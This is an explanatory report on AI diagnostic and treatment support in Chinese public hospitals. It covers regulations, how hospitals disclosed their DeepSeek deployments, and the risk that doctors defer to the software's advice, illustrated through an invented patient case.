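# AI decision support for diagnosis and treatment in Chinese public hospitals: the doctor's role and the risk of deference

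## How decision support enters a doctor's work in a Chinese public hospital

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to offer a doctor diagnoses, warnings or treatment recommendations. *The Willingness of Doctors to Adopt Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first such systems to the 1980s. In 2023 China's National Health Commission, which oversees the health system, issued a policy to promote them. Public hospitals use them to mark lesions on scans and to check prescriptions. More recently, some hospitals have added large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers and can draft a diagnosis or treatment plan from a patient's record.

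The doctor still has to make the decision and answer for it. It is harder to establish whether the doctor really makes it or mostly passes on the system's advice. That depends largely on who is using the system, how much time they have, and when the advice appears.

### Hospitals, patients and doctors

China sorts its hospitals into three grades. Primary hospitals provide preventive, basic medical and rehabilitation care to their community. Secondary hospitals serve several communities and do some teaching and research. Tertiary hospitals serve whole cities, provinces or the country. The secondary and tertiary grades include 4,845 public general hospitals, according to *Pediatric care cover expanded nationwide* in People's Daily.

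Patients in China concentrate in tertiary hospitals, the top grade. The National Health Commission's *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025), its statistical bulletin for 2024, reports that 4,111 of 38,710 hospitals were tertiary, about 11%. They received 2.87 billion of the 4.5 billion hospital visits that year, or 64%, and filled 89.6% of their beds, compared with 73.1% in secondary hospitals and 53.6% in primary ones. Public hospitals made up less than a third of all hospitals but handled 83.7% of hospital visits.

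The load is still growing. Health institutions of every kind received 10.65 billion visits in 2025, 510 million more than the year before, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026). A little over half of these, 5.65 billion, were to primary-level institutions such as community health centres, township health centres and village clinics, according to the Commission's summary of its 2025 bulletin, *2025年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报新闻解读稿* (2026).

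The government would like to spread patients across more hospitals. Insurance reimbursement varies by type of hospital, according to the Commonwealth Fund's account of the Chinese system. The latest five-year health plan also limits the size of tertiary hospitals and directs new beds to underserved regions (China Policy, *national health 15th 5-year plan*).

According to the 2025 summary, China has 3.78 doctors per 1,000 people, assistant doctors included, and this is not an especially low number. The Korean outlet OhmyNews attributes the shortage to uneven distribution, since the best staff and equipment cluster in large hospitals in large cities. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 73% of the 332 respondents in tertiary hospitals had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 12% of the 118 in primary and secondary hospitals. Respondents were recruited online, so these shares describe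 the profession only loosely. The uneven distribution of staff and equipment is the usual argument for decision support in small hospitals, while the argument in large ones is mostly about time.

Official averages understate how many patients a doctor sees in an outpatient clinic. In 2024 a doctor in a public hospital handled an average of 7.2 outpatient visits a day, plus 2.2 days of inpatient care. The average was 7.4 visits in tertiary hospitals and 16.3 in community health centres. Public hospitals had 3.77 billion visits that year. At 7.2 a day over some 250 working days, this implies about 2.1 million doctors, roughly a third of the 6.08 million health professionals on the hospitals' payroll. The average therefore probably counts every doctor on the staff, including those who spent the day in theatre, in radiology or on a ward. A doctor holding an outpatient clinic must see many more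 than seven patients. The official bulletin doesn't report minutes per visit, but as an illustration, a doctor who saw forty patients in a four-hour morning would have six minutes for each, including typing.

Doctors rise in rank from resident to attending, associate chief and chief physician. In the tertiary hospitals of the same survey, 30% of respondents were residents. Medical graduates usually spend about three years in residency training, mostly in larger hospitals, and rotate among departments under supervision. On a ward, the resident typically takes the history, types the notes and enters the orders, which a senior doctor then reviews on rounds. The first person to see the software's advice is therefore often the one with the least experience to judge it by. Residents also worry that they may never learn a skill because the software always did the task, a concern that hardly applies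 to a chief physician. In the literature, "deskilling" covers both this and the loss of a skill a doctor once had.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of decision support uses rules and a knowledge base. It checks the coded parts of the record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, allergies and drug orders, against rules that specialists have written from guidelines. For example, a rule might show a bleeding warning if the patient takes warfarin and the doctor orders levofloxacin. For diagnosis, the knowledge base links each disease to its typical findings, and the program ranks diseases by how well they match the findings in the record. The same record always produces the same output, and a doctor who doubts a warning can, in principle, look up the rule behind it.

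Such a system can check only what people have typed in, so a drug that nobody entered triggers no rule. It also has to convert free text into standard terms before it can apply any rule. In *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）*, a report by Yang (2026) for the state news agency's website, Li Wenyou, chairman of a company that makes software for traditional Chinese medicine, says that experienced practitioners have at least three ways of writing that a patient has a poor appetite, and that the program has to map all of them to one term. Too many warnings are a more familiar problem. If most are irrelevant to the patient, doctors learn to click them away, including the relevant ones.

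Image-reading models are trained on examples instead of being given written rules. Developers collect many scans on which radiologists have outlined the lesions, and adjust a neural network until its marks agree with those outlines. Given a new scan, the network scores each suspicious region, and the software draws a box around every region whose score exceeds a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more lesions but produces more false alarms. The model marks only the kinds of lesion it was trained to mark, so a lung-nodule model will not mark a broken rib, however obvious the fracture is.

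An LLM takes in text and produces text. The hospital's software combines the complaint, history and test results with an instruction such as "list the likely diagnoses with reasons". The model then generates an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. The answer might be a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings, or a plan of tests and drugs. Some hospitals run the model on their own computers (private deployment) so that patient data stay inside the hospital network.

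Some LLM tools answer entirely from patterns the model learned in training, which leaves the doctor no source to check. Others use retrieval. The software first searches a store of guidelines, drug leaflets or similar documents, gives the model the best-matching passages along with the record, and displays the references beside the answer. The doctor can then check the answer against its sources, though this takes minutes the doctor may not have. The search may still return an outdated or irrelevant passage, or the model may draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support, and the wrong answer will read as smoothly as a right one. Unlike a rule system, an LLM can also give different answers for the same record at different times.

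Products often combine these methods. Li's company links a knowledge graph (a network of linked medical facts) to an LLM, and the system questions the patient, names the disorder, drafts a prescription and reviews it. Li says the graph holds the experience of individual masters in a form that people can inspect, while the LLM adds breadth. He is describing his own product, but dividing the functions this way is sensible.

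### One patient, five pieces of software

Doctors once had to open a separate application to get help with a scan or a diagnosis, whereas newer systems put prompts inside the screens that doctors already use, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports of some community health centres. A prompt in the patient's record appears whether or not the doctor asks for help, and it may appear before the doctor has started thinking about the case.

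Mrs Lin, an invented patient, is 58 and comes to the respiratory clinic of a tertiary hospital with a cough that has lasted three weeks. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, which a different hospital prescribed for an irregular heartbeat. The clinic is also invented and has every kind of decision support tool, while a real clinic may have only some of them.

Before her visit, Mrs Lin, a hypothetical patient, answers questions on her phone in the waiting room. According to OhmyNews, a hospital in Jinan uses software that asks patients about their symptoms, current medicines and whether they are getting better or worse. It sends the doctor a report and lets the doctor import the answers into the record. Mrs Lin's doctor can read the report, correct it, import it or ignore it. The report contains no diagnosis, but it arrives before the doctor has met her and shapes which questions still seem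 worth asking. When asked about medicines, Mrs Lin thinks of her cough and enters a cough syrup, but leaves out her warfarin.

The doctor orders a chest CT, and the software draws a box around a 6 mm nodule in the right lung. The radiologist can keep the box, delete it or add other findings. Whether the radiologist sees the software's marks before or after reading the scan depends on how the hospital has set up the system. The head of imaging at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou described to Yang a night-time emergency in which the marks come first. The software marks a suspected brain haemorrhage 5 to 10 seconds after the images reach the server, and the doctor on duty then concentrates on the marked area.

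Yang's report also describes a case from Ju County in Shandong where the order was reversed. A doctor at a township health centre saw nothing abnormal on an elderly patient's chest CT. The county hospital's software then analysed the same images remotely and found a 3 mm ground-glass nodule (a faint hazy spot), which led to surgery. One success that a hospital chose to tell a journalist about is weak evidence of how often this happens. But this order is useful for studying deference, because the doctor judged the scan before the software analysed it.

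Mrs Lin's scan also shows an enlarged lymph node beside the windpipe. The nodule software doesn't detect lymph nodes, and the radiologist, with a queue of scans waiting, confirms the software's box and moves on to the next scan.

When the radiology report reaches the clinic, a panel next to the record fills with an LLM's draft diagnosis. It lists pneumonia first, then tuberculosis, then lung cancer, and suggests a sputum test and a follow-up scan. The doctor can copy the list, edit it, type a further question or close the panel. The advice may well appear before the doctor has formed a view, unless the software stays blank until the doctor enters a provisional diagnosis. The draft is less independent than a second opinion because the model had only the record to work from, and the record now lacks both the warfarin and the lymph node.

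The doctor diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes levofloxacin, an antibiotic that can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding. A rule system then checks the prescription. Its advice comes after the doctor has formed a view, and the doctor can usually cancel the prescription, change it, or override the warning, perhaps with a typed reason. No warning appears for Mrs Lin because her record doesn't mention warfarin. The screen looks the same whether the system found no interaction or lacked the information to check for one.

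Finally, an LLM drafts the visit note, including a line saying that the patient takes no regular medicines. The doctor accepts or rewrites the draft, then signs it. The decision has already been made by this point, but the draft may be the first full account of the reasoning behind it. The doctor now reads that reasoning instead of having to write it.

### Deference and error rates

*Deference* means adopting the software's advice in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the advice is right. If Mrs Lin's doctor copied "pneumonia" from the panel without considering whether it was correct, the doctor deferred, even if Mrs Lin does have pneumonia.

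*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, or to miss what the software did not flag. A doctor can treat a harmless shadow because the software put a box around it, or overlook something because no box or warning drew attention to it, as happened with the lymph node. The second kind of error is harder to study because the log contains no bad advice for an investigator to find.

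*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who dismisses every suggestion never defers to the software, but does not rely on it appropriately either. To measure reliance, a researcher has to know the correct answer and what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. Ordinary hospital records seldom include the doctor's initial judgment.

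Deference does more harm the more often the software is wrong. Two measures of its accuracy are *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients whom a test flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose that an image model scores 90% on both, and that 50 of 1,000 people scanned have the disease. The model flags 45 of the 50 sick people and misses 5, but it also flags 95 of the 950 healthy people. Only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 32%. A doctor who accepted every flag would be wrong about two times in three, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

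The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. If 500 of the 1,000 had the disease, as might happen in a specialist clinic that sees mostly referred cases, the same model would flag 450 of them and 50 healthy people, and 90% of its flags would be correct. A resident who learns to trust the flags in such a clinic could trust them too much in a screening programme, where the disease is rarer and a smaller share of flags is correct.

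### What a signature can show

A signature identifies the doctor who takes responsibility for a decision but gives very little information about how that doctor reached it. Three doctors might sign the same note on Mrs Lin. One examined her, concluded that she had pneumonia and then noticed that the decision-support panel agreed. Another read the panel first, considered the alternatives and found no reason to object. A third clicked "accept" with thirty people still waiting. On a ward, the signature may reveal even less about the reasoning, because a senior doctor can sign off a note that a resident adopted from a draft.

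A high rate of agreement between doctors and software doesn't show whether the doctors are using their own judgment, because excellent software and inattentive doctors would both produce it. A provisional diagnosis time-stamped before the advice would be better evidence, as would a log of which references the doctor opened and what they changed in the draft. But a doctor who thought hard for a minute and changed nothing would look much the same in the log as one who spent that minute on the phone.

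## What the rules require of doctors and hospitals

Chinese officials have written much more about who must decide than about how to decide. Their texts show the role they intend for doctors, which may differ from what doctors do when many patients are waiting. To require independent judgement and not only a signature, a regulator would have to define that judgement and make hospitals keep evidence of it.

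### Who has to decide

The clearest ban on using AI in place of a doctor applies to online diagnosis and treatment, and comes from the National Health Commission's trial rules, *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022). Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before they see patients, and forbids AI software from impersonating or replacing them. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription, and forbids the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

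Local authorities have since repeated the ban. *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions* (Liang, 2023) reported that Beijing's health commission had included it in a draft rule. In early 2025, Hunan's medical insurance bureau included it in a notice about prescriptions for drugs that patients buy at pharmacies.

Mrs Lin, the invented patient with the cough, saw her doctor in person, so the ban doesn't cover her levofloxacin. Du Yuantai, a vice-president of Beijing Hospital, told the newspaper *Health News* that the 2022 rules only applied the health sector's existing requirements for physical hospitals to online care. If he is right, the ban expresses a general principle, but its wording covers only online care.

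The rules also don't define "automatically." Some products, such as the traditional Chinese medicine software that Li Wenyou's company sells, draft a prescription for the doctor to approve. On a narrow reading, one click by the doctor makes that prescription the doctor's own. A broader reading would treat the prescription as automatic if the doctor signed it without seriously considering it. The narrow reading is probably the one used in practice, because the Commission has since encouraged software that recommends drugs.

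The older *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范（2017年版）* (2017) was far more detailed. It set minimum requirements for hospitals that used AI-assisted diagnosis, covering software with a major influence on clinical decisions such as the choice of treatment or whether to perform an invasive procedure. At least two doctors, each with five or more years of relevant clinical experience, had to make the decision and issue the diagnostic opinion. The software's output could not be used as the final diagnosis.

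The norms also limited who could learn to use such software. A trainee had to hold at least the rank of attending doctor, complete six months of systematic training, including 20 hours of theory, and take part in 20 cases. Very experienced doctors could skip the training if they had handled 300 cases in five years without a serious adverse event. A resident could not have accepted Mrs Lin's draft diagnosis on their own.

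Even so, the norms covered doctors' seniority but not when they should consult the software, so two chief physicians could both read its answer before forming their own judgment and then agree with it.

### From restricted technology to national target

Regulators used to restrict diagnostic AI. A national list, *限制临床应用的医疗技术（2015版）* (2015), put AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment in the same group as proton therapy and stem-cell transplants. Regulators considered the technologies in this group safe and effective, but so difficult and risky that hospitals should meet conditions before using them.

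By 2022, AI-assisted diagnosis was no longer on the national list of restricted technologies. The Inner Mongolia Health Commission's *转发国家卫生健康委办公厅关于印发国家限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知* (2022) lists the twelve technologies that remained, including AI-assisted treatment, which in these rules means robotic surgery. According to the Anhui Health Commission's *关于印发安徽省限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知* (2022), five technologies left the national list that year. Anhui moved three of them to a provincial list, a type of skin transplant and two kinds of surgery on the skull and face, but not diagnostic AI. Removing diagnostic AI from the national list may well have ended the two-doctor rule, but the list alone isn't enough to confirm this.

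Two years later, in 2024, the National Health Commission promoted the technology in a reference guide, *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, which describes 84 uses of AI in health care. Mrs Lin's clinic has several of them. For general practitioners, the software uses the complaint, history, examination and test results to recommend diagnoses, further tests, drugs and referrals. For specialists, it recommends treatment plans and retrieves similar cases. A language model can draft everything from outpatient notes to discharge summaries.

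The officials who wrote the guide were careful to describe software as assisting doctors in diagnosis and treatment. They used the word "replace" for other staff, in the entry on patients' enquiries, where software replaces the traditional hospital guides and human customer service. In some entries, the software checks the doctor's work. One describes a program that searches radiology reports for omissions, contradictions and misjudgements. The entries on diagnosis describe the benefits that officials expect, but give no error rates and no instructions for a doctor who suspects that the software's advice is wrong.

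On 4 November 2025, Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reported that five national authorities had set targets for AI use in a joint document, the Implementation Opinions. The full text is in the National Health Commission's *国家卫生健康委员会公报* (2025). By 2027, the authorities want health institutions to widely use diagnostic assistance in primary care and decision support in specialist departments. By 2030, diagnostic assistance should reach almost every primary-care institution, and secondary and tertiary hospitals should generally use AI to read images and support clinical decisions.

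They also call for image software to progress from detecting one disease to detecting several in the same organ. Such software might have flagged Mrs Lin's lymph node, or at least made the radiologist less likely to stop looking after finding the nodule.

The authorities expect the system of standards for medical AI to be "basically complete" by 2030, the same year they expect its use in primary care to be nearly universal. Many hospitals will therefore install the software before the standards are finished. The Opinions don't repeat the 2022 ban on replacing the doctor, and convey the doctor's role mainly through the word "assist".

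Provincial plans have similar goals. The Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* aims for large-scale use of decision support in medical institutions by 2028 and routine use of diagnostic assistance in primary care.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's plan for medical AI, *关于印发《上海市发展医学人工智能工作方案（2025—2027年）》的通知* (2024), is industrial policy as much as health policy. The city wants to become a globally influential centre for medical AI, and the plan opens with basic research, algorithms and computing power. That year, Shanghai's economy and health commissions and internet regulator also invited projects that use large models to assist diagnosis across many diseases and parts of the body.

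National policy has continued on this course in 2026. GMT8 Press' *National Health Commission* (2026) reports a notice directing urban community health institutions to explore AI-assisted diagnosis, automatic prescription checks and records drafted from speech. An instruction to explore is weaker than a coverage target, but the purpose is again to make medical staff more efficient.

Hospitals also have an incentive to install decision support, because the Commission grades their electronic record systems and requires it for the higher grades. A hospital can earn such a grade by connecting the software properly to its records, whether or not its doctors judge the software's advice well.

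### When software counts as a medical device

Registration is supposed to catch bad software before doctors rely on it. The National Health and Family Planning Commission (2015), then the health ministry, barred hospitals from using a technology on patients until the drug regulator had approved the devices it depends on. The 2017 norms applied the same condition to diagnostic AI.

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. The Beijing Medical Products Administration's *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南（征求意见稿）*, a draft guide for inspecting manufacturers, defines an AI medical device as one that works from "medical device data" and uses AI to achieve a medical purpose. Such software is in class II or class III. In general, software that only processes or measures an image is in class II, while new software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is in class III.

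The program that found Mrs Lin's nodule fits the definition because it reads CT scans to find disease. To register it, the manufacturer has to describe the conditions for its use, including the setting (a health check, an outpatient clinic or a ward), the patients, the type of scanner, the scan settings and the range of nodule sizes. Approval therefore guarantees less than a doctor might assume, because a hospital with an older scanner could be using an approved product outside those conditions. The box around the nodule would not show this.

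An LLM that a hospital installs itself is much harder to classify, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether the hospital needs a registration for it. Mrs Lin's scan and laboratory results come from medical devices, but her account of her cough and her doctor's typed notes don't. A general-purpose model also has no medical purpose until somebody at the hospital instructs it to list likely diagnoses. The hospital may then change the instruction, add a store of guidelines or switch to a newer model, and each change can alter the advice. It isn't obvious which version would need registering, or whether the hospital or the company that trained the model would apply.

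Officials expect companies to register decision-support products they develop for sale. In a 2025 call for innovative AI devices, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Medical Products Administration required each decision-support project to be led by the organisation that intended to apply for registration. The product also had to be close to its final form, which is hard to achieve with a model that a hospital's computer department keeps adjusting. For large medical models, the five authorities propose a filing procedure and tests of the applications built on them, but they don't explain in their Opinions what either would involve.

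DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models hospitals can download for private deployment. The Shenzhen Health Commission's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读* records that an expert consensus on deploying DeepSeek in medical institutions came out on 29 March 2025. Some hospitals had already installed the model by then, including a public hospital in Fuyang, Anhui, which had one by February. The Institute of Medical Information at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences organised the drafting. Shenzhen's officials call the consensus a practical guide for hospitals across the country, but it is only a set of recommendations that specialists agreed on.

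### What counts as checking the advice

The rules require a doctor to make the final diagnosis. But the 2017 norms, the 2022 rules and the 2025 Opinions don't specify whether the doctor should form an opinion before reading the software's answer, or open the references beside it. They also don't set aside any time for this. In a six-minute appointment, two minutes spent on references would take up a third of the visit.

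The rules on audit are more developed, at least for online consultations. The National Health Commission requires hospitals to keep a traceable record of the whole consultation. They must keep medical records for at least 15 years, and written exchanges, audio and video for at least three. Provincial platforms collect data including prescriptions, drug use, complaints and adverse events. The list of priority data doesn't mention the software's advice or the doctor's opinion before seeing that advice. An inspector could use these data to find a dangerous prescription, but might not be able to tell whether software had suggested it.

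The same rules encourage provinces to use AI to judge whether online treatment is reasonable. One program could therefore advise a doctor on a decision and another could review it afterwards, while inspectors would have no rule for determining how much thought the doctor gave it.

The 2017 norms came closer to requiring an audit of diagnostic AI itself. Hospitals had to save and report data on every case, follow up with patients and undergo assessments. One measure was the rate of diagnostic agreement, or how often a diagnosis proved right.

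The rules contain even less about doctors overriding the software. They offer no particular protection or credit if Mrs Lin's doctor rejects the software's first suggestion and turns out to be right, and the log may show the rejected suggestion if the doctor turns out to be wrong. A cautious doctor could conclude that agreeing is safer, however a court would later judge the case. One remedy would be to state that a doctor may depart from the advice for a recorded reason. Recording reasons would also take time, so this would work best for serious decisions and badly for frequent, irrelevant warnings.

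The Opinions set out plans for evaluation standards that depend on a product's users, purpose and risk, and for closer supervision of medical quality. They don't assign anyone to examine how doctors respond to wrong advice from AI. Shenzhen's index for evaluating medical AI has 18 detailed indicators, including data security, the risk of the generated content and how far AI has spread into different settings, but none of their titles refers to doctors checking or overriding the software.

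In the same document, the Shenzhen Health Commission concedes that, as of April 2025, the city had no effective mechanism for monitoring the potential risks of medical AI and giving early warning of them. It also warns that people who decide for themselves will use AI well, while those who follow it blindly may come to harm. This warning is about users in general and appears in a discussion of the digital divide, but it describes deference better than the national rules do. However, the commission treats deference as a weakness of the user and says little about the user's working conditions.

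### The official case for doing both

Officials present wider use and safe use as parts of the same programme. Huanqiu's *促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务* quotes a National Health Commission official who lists more uses, better services and guaranteed safety among the policy's aims, and does not suggest that they might conflict.

The 2024 guide offers a partial argument for this view. If software takes the patient's history before the appointment, the doctor types less and has more time to talk with the patient. If it suggests diagnoses to a general practitioner, the doctor may consider a disease they would not have thought of. The doctor still makes the decisions in both cases.

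This argument is reasonable, and its first part would help with the shortage of time that makes deference likely. But a hospital can use the saved time for checking or for seeing more patients. The guide lists lower staff costs among the benefits of image-reading software, which suggests that doctors will not get all of the saved time back.

The second part is harder to reconcile with independent judgement. General practitioners with little specialist training have the most to gain from the software's suggestions but are the least able to recognise a bad one. The 2017 norms dealt with this by reserving diagnostic AI for experienced doctors. The 2030 target reverses that approach by aiming for nearly complete coverage in primary care. This could still be the better policy, because a township doctor with no specialist nearby might do more good with advice that is usually right than with none,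 even if the doctor catches only some of the errors. That argument is weaker for large hospitals, which already employ senior doctors who could check the advice if they had the time.

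## What hospitals say about the systems they have installed

The rules leave much of the testing of language models to the hospitals that install them. Hospitals publish little about these tests, but they announce new systems on their websites and on WeChat, China's main messaging app. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such announcements from China's 100 top-ranked hospitals with published research on DeepSeek.

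### Fifty-eight systems in 48 hospitals

Researchers searched each hospital's website and official WeChat account in May 2025 and again in late June. They counted an announcement only if the hospital said it had installed DeepSeek and gave some detail about the specialty, task, performance, risks or management. They left out plans and general articles about DeepSeek.

One researcher coded the announcements and a second checked all the coding. They disagreed on 23 of 348 decisions and settled these by discussion. The coding recorded each item, such as a particular risk, as either "yes" or "no or not mentioned", so a hospital that tested its model thoroughly but never wrote about it would look the same as one that did no testing.

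The search found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 hospitals. The first was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model. Within a month there were 37 systems in 33 hospitals. (The paper's abstract gives 37 hospitals, which seems to be a slip.)

Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 DeepSeek systems to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. The intended uses were therefore not mainly low-risk work such as drafting notes, a possibility Jiang and colleagues had considered. Many systems had several uses, and 29 also handled clinical documents and 28 appointments.

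The announcements were often vague about what the hospital had installed. Hospitals named no specialty for 41 systems and no DeepSeek version for 32. Even the name "R1" may not identify the exact model, because hospitals can also run distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Lv, Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* that the larger models are more accurate but cost more, and that distilled ones suit small hospitals with fewer resources. Two hospitals that both announce "DeepSeek" could therefore be giving their doctors advice of quite different quality.

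### What hospitals disclosed about testing

Hospitals mentioned an assessment before use for 21 of the 58 systems and gave results for 13. They named possible risks for only five. No hospital described the test cases, the method or how it calculated the results.

Twelve of the 13 results were accuracy figures, and the other was a response time of under three seconds. For diagnosis, the accuracy figures ranged from 90% for myasthenia gravis (a disease that weakens the muscles) and cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart) to 100% for negative pathology sections. For treatment, they ranged from 85% for general use to 95% for lung disease.

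These numbers mean little without the missing details. If the 100% came from a test on healthy tissue alone, a program that called every slide negative would also have scored 100%, even though it would miss every cancer it was shown. The 95% for lung disease would cover Mrs Lin, but several treatments may be acceptable for one patient, so someone had to judge which recommendations were right. The score could depend heavily on who judged them and whether they had already seen the model's answer.

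Jiang and colleagues accept that some hospitals may have tested their systems without publishing the details, perhaps because of confidentiality agreements. They still believe that most did no comprehensive assessment, since so little time passed between DeepSeek's release and its installation. This reasoning is convincing for the hospitals that installed it in February, but less so for the 21 systems installed after the first month.

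A few hospitals reported safeguards. The Children's Hospital of Fudan University said it had an evaluation framework for monitoring DeepSeek's use in clinical decisions, but gave no details. Five hospitals listed other measures, most often careful selection of training data. Only one mentioned tracing citations, which would help a doctor check an answer, and only one said that the physician was ultimately accountable. The others may have thought the physician's accountability too obvious to state, as it is already an assumption of national policy.

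### The comparison with published studies

Jiang and colleagues also searched two research databases and found 27 studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases. Early adopters could hardly have based their decision on these studies. The first came out on 28 February 2025, more than two weeks after the first hospital installed the model, and 20 came out after May.

The studies' accuracy figures were mostly lower than those the hospitals reported. For diagnosis, they ranged from 62% to 88.9% when researchers compared the model's answers with a known correct diagnosis, and from 75.5% to 92.5% when clinical experts judged the answers. For treatment, they ranged from 63.9% to 87%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals tend to overstate DeepSeek's performance and underreport its risks.

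The evidence that performance is overstated is weaker than this conclusion suggests. None of the 27 studies tested a system that a hospital had installed, and the diseases and tasks differed. The scores also measured different things. When experts had rated answers from 1 to 5, Jiang and colleagues converted the rating to a percentage, so 4.5 became 87.5%, although an average rating of 4.5 doesn't mean that 87.5% of the answers were right.

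Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. A model that gets 18 of 21 cases right scores 86%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%. The discussion section by Jiang and colleagues also gives a wider range for diagnostic accuracy in the studies, up to 100%. The hospitals' figures are therefore at the top of the published range but not clearly outside it. This is what one would expect if only hospitals with good results announced them.

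The studies are also a weak standard for judging hospitals, because twenty-two of them used simulated cases. Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed research on DeepSeek and still found the evidence mostly low in quality and reliant on simulations.

Researchers and hospitals differ more clearly in the risks they report. Researchers raised risks in 17 of the 27 studies, and in 13 of them the risk was an inappropriate recommendation. Hospitals mentioned that risk for one of their 58 systems, although most were intended for diagnosis. Scientific papers usually have a limitations section and publicity doesn't, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a doctor who learned about a system from the hospital's announcement would get little idea of how it might fail.

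### The missing row on over-reliance

Before reading the announcements, Jiang and colleagues listed risks to look for, including clinicians relying too much on the model. Their table of results has no row for this risk, most likely because they found no mention of it in any of the 58 disclosures or 27 studies. They write in the discussion that hospitals and studies alike had overlooked it.

Announcements made when a system goes live, and studies that score a model's answers to written cases, don't show that doctors were using the advice well. At launch, a hospital has not yet seen how its doctors respond to the system, and the studies include no doctors who could rely on the answers. Neither source was likely to reveal deference, even if it was common.

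### "Too fast, too soon"

In a 2025 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Zeng and colleagues warned that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". In the news report *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, Shen called the commentary a rare voice of caution in China.

Zeng and colleagues were most concerned that DeepSeek gives plausible but wrong answers. They argued that some doctors would rely on these answers uncritically, which could lead to wrong diagnoses or biased treatment. More cautious doctors would have to verify the answers, often when time was short, which could slow their work. Zeng and colleagues also pointed out that private deployment makes each hospital responsible for its own data security, and that many hospitals are poorly equipped for this.

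The commentary is an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't measure how often doctors accept bad advice. Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist at Tsinghua University who co-wrote it, described the problem to The Wire China as one of missing procedures. He said the whole chain of steps for training, evaluating, testing and monitoring a medical model "has not been clearly defined".

The main argument for moving quickly is that AI would save doctors time. In *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals*, Chen and Zhang (2025) wrote in February that AI could streamline work and reduce the mental burden on staff. They described DeepSeek as widely deployed in tertiary hospitals since January, which is hard to reconcile with the first installation among the top 100 hospitals being on 10 February.

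Two months later, Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, reported a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. A gain that large is believable because much of follow-up consists of routine calls. OhmyNews reported that an AI system at West China Hospital in Chengdu had made 793,000 such calls by November 2025. But faster follow-up does not show that diagnosis has improved.

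In Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs*, Zhou Jian, president of Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, compares medical AI to a self-driving system with the doctor in the driver's seat. He argues that once AI can handle 80% of routine treatments, doctors will be able to concentrate on complex cases and on talking with patients.

This would be a benefit if hospitals could reliably tell which cases are routine. Mrs Lin's cough looked routine, but her warfarin and enlarged lymph node complicated the case. If software had classed her case as routine, she would not have received the attention she needed. Zhou's comparison also raises a concern, because a driver who rarely has to steer may stop watching the road.

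In January 2026, the head of the national medical centre for infectious diseases in Shanghai spoke out against putting AI throughout the electronic record system, according to China News Service's *読影支援や遠隔診療で活躍* (2026). He feared that doctors who depended on AI from their training onwards would not learn to reason clinically and so would be unable to tell when the AI was wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the reported gains come from follow-up calls and paperwork, while most of the feared harm comes from diagnosis and treatment. A hospital could automate calls and paperwork quickly and take longer over diagnosis and treatment, but many of the top hospitals introduced AI for all four within a few months.

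### What hospitals claimed in 2026

By 2026, hospitals had been using AI long enough to report results. In one of the more specific claims, Hong Guobin, head of imaging at Zhujiang Hospital, told Yang that missed lung nodules fell by about 18% after the hospital began using AI, and that the software saves 40% of basic reading time in initial screening.

This kind of claim is more useful than an accuracy score because it is about doctors working with the software. But the figure is the hospital's own, and Yang's report cites no publication, comparison period or number of scans. It is also unclear whether the 18% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If radiologists used to miss 20 of every 100 nodules, they would now miss about 16 in the first case and two in the second.

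Counting missed nodules requires knowing how many there were. The best way to find out would be for experts to reread a sample of scans from before and after the change without knowing the original reports. A hospital might instead count the nodules that the software found and the radiologist hadn't, but this would credit the software with every extra nodule it marked and would not count those that both missed. The claim also leaves out false alarms, which can lead to further scans and worry for healthy patients.

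Zhang Shuyang, president of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, told Yang that the average time to diagnose a rare disease in China had fallen from four years to four weeks. Yang attributes the drop to the hospital's rare-disease model, but the hospital has not yet extended that model to the national network of rare-disease hospitals, so the model can't explain much of a change in a national average. The network, which lets hospitals share cases and expertise, may have contributed more. The average could also leave out patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

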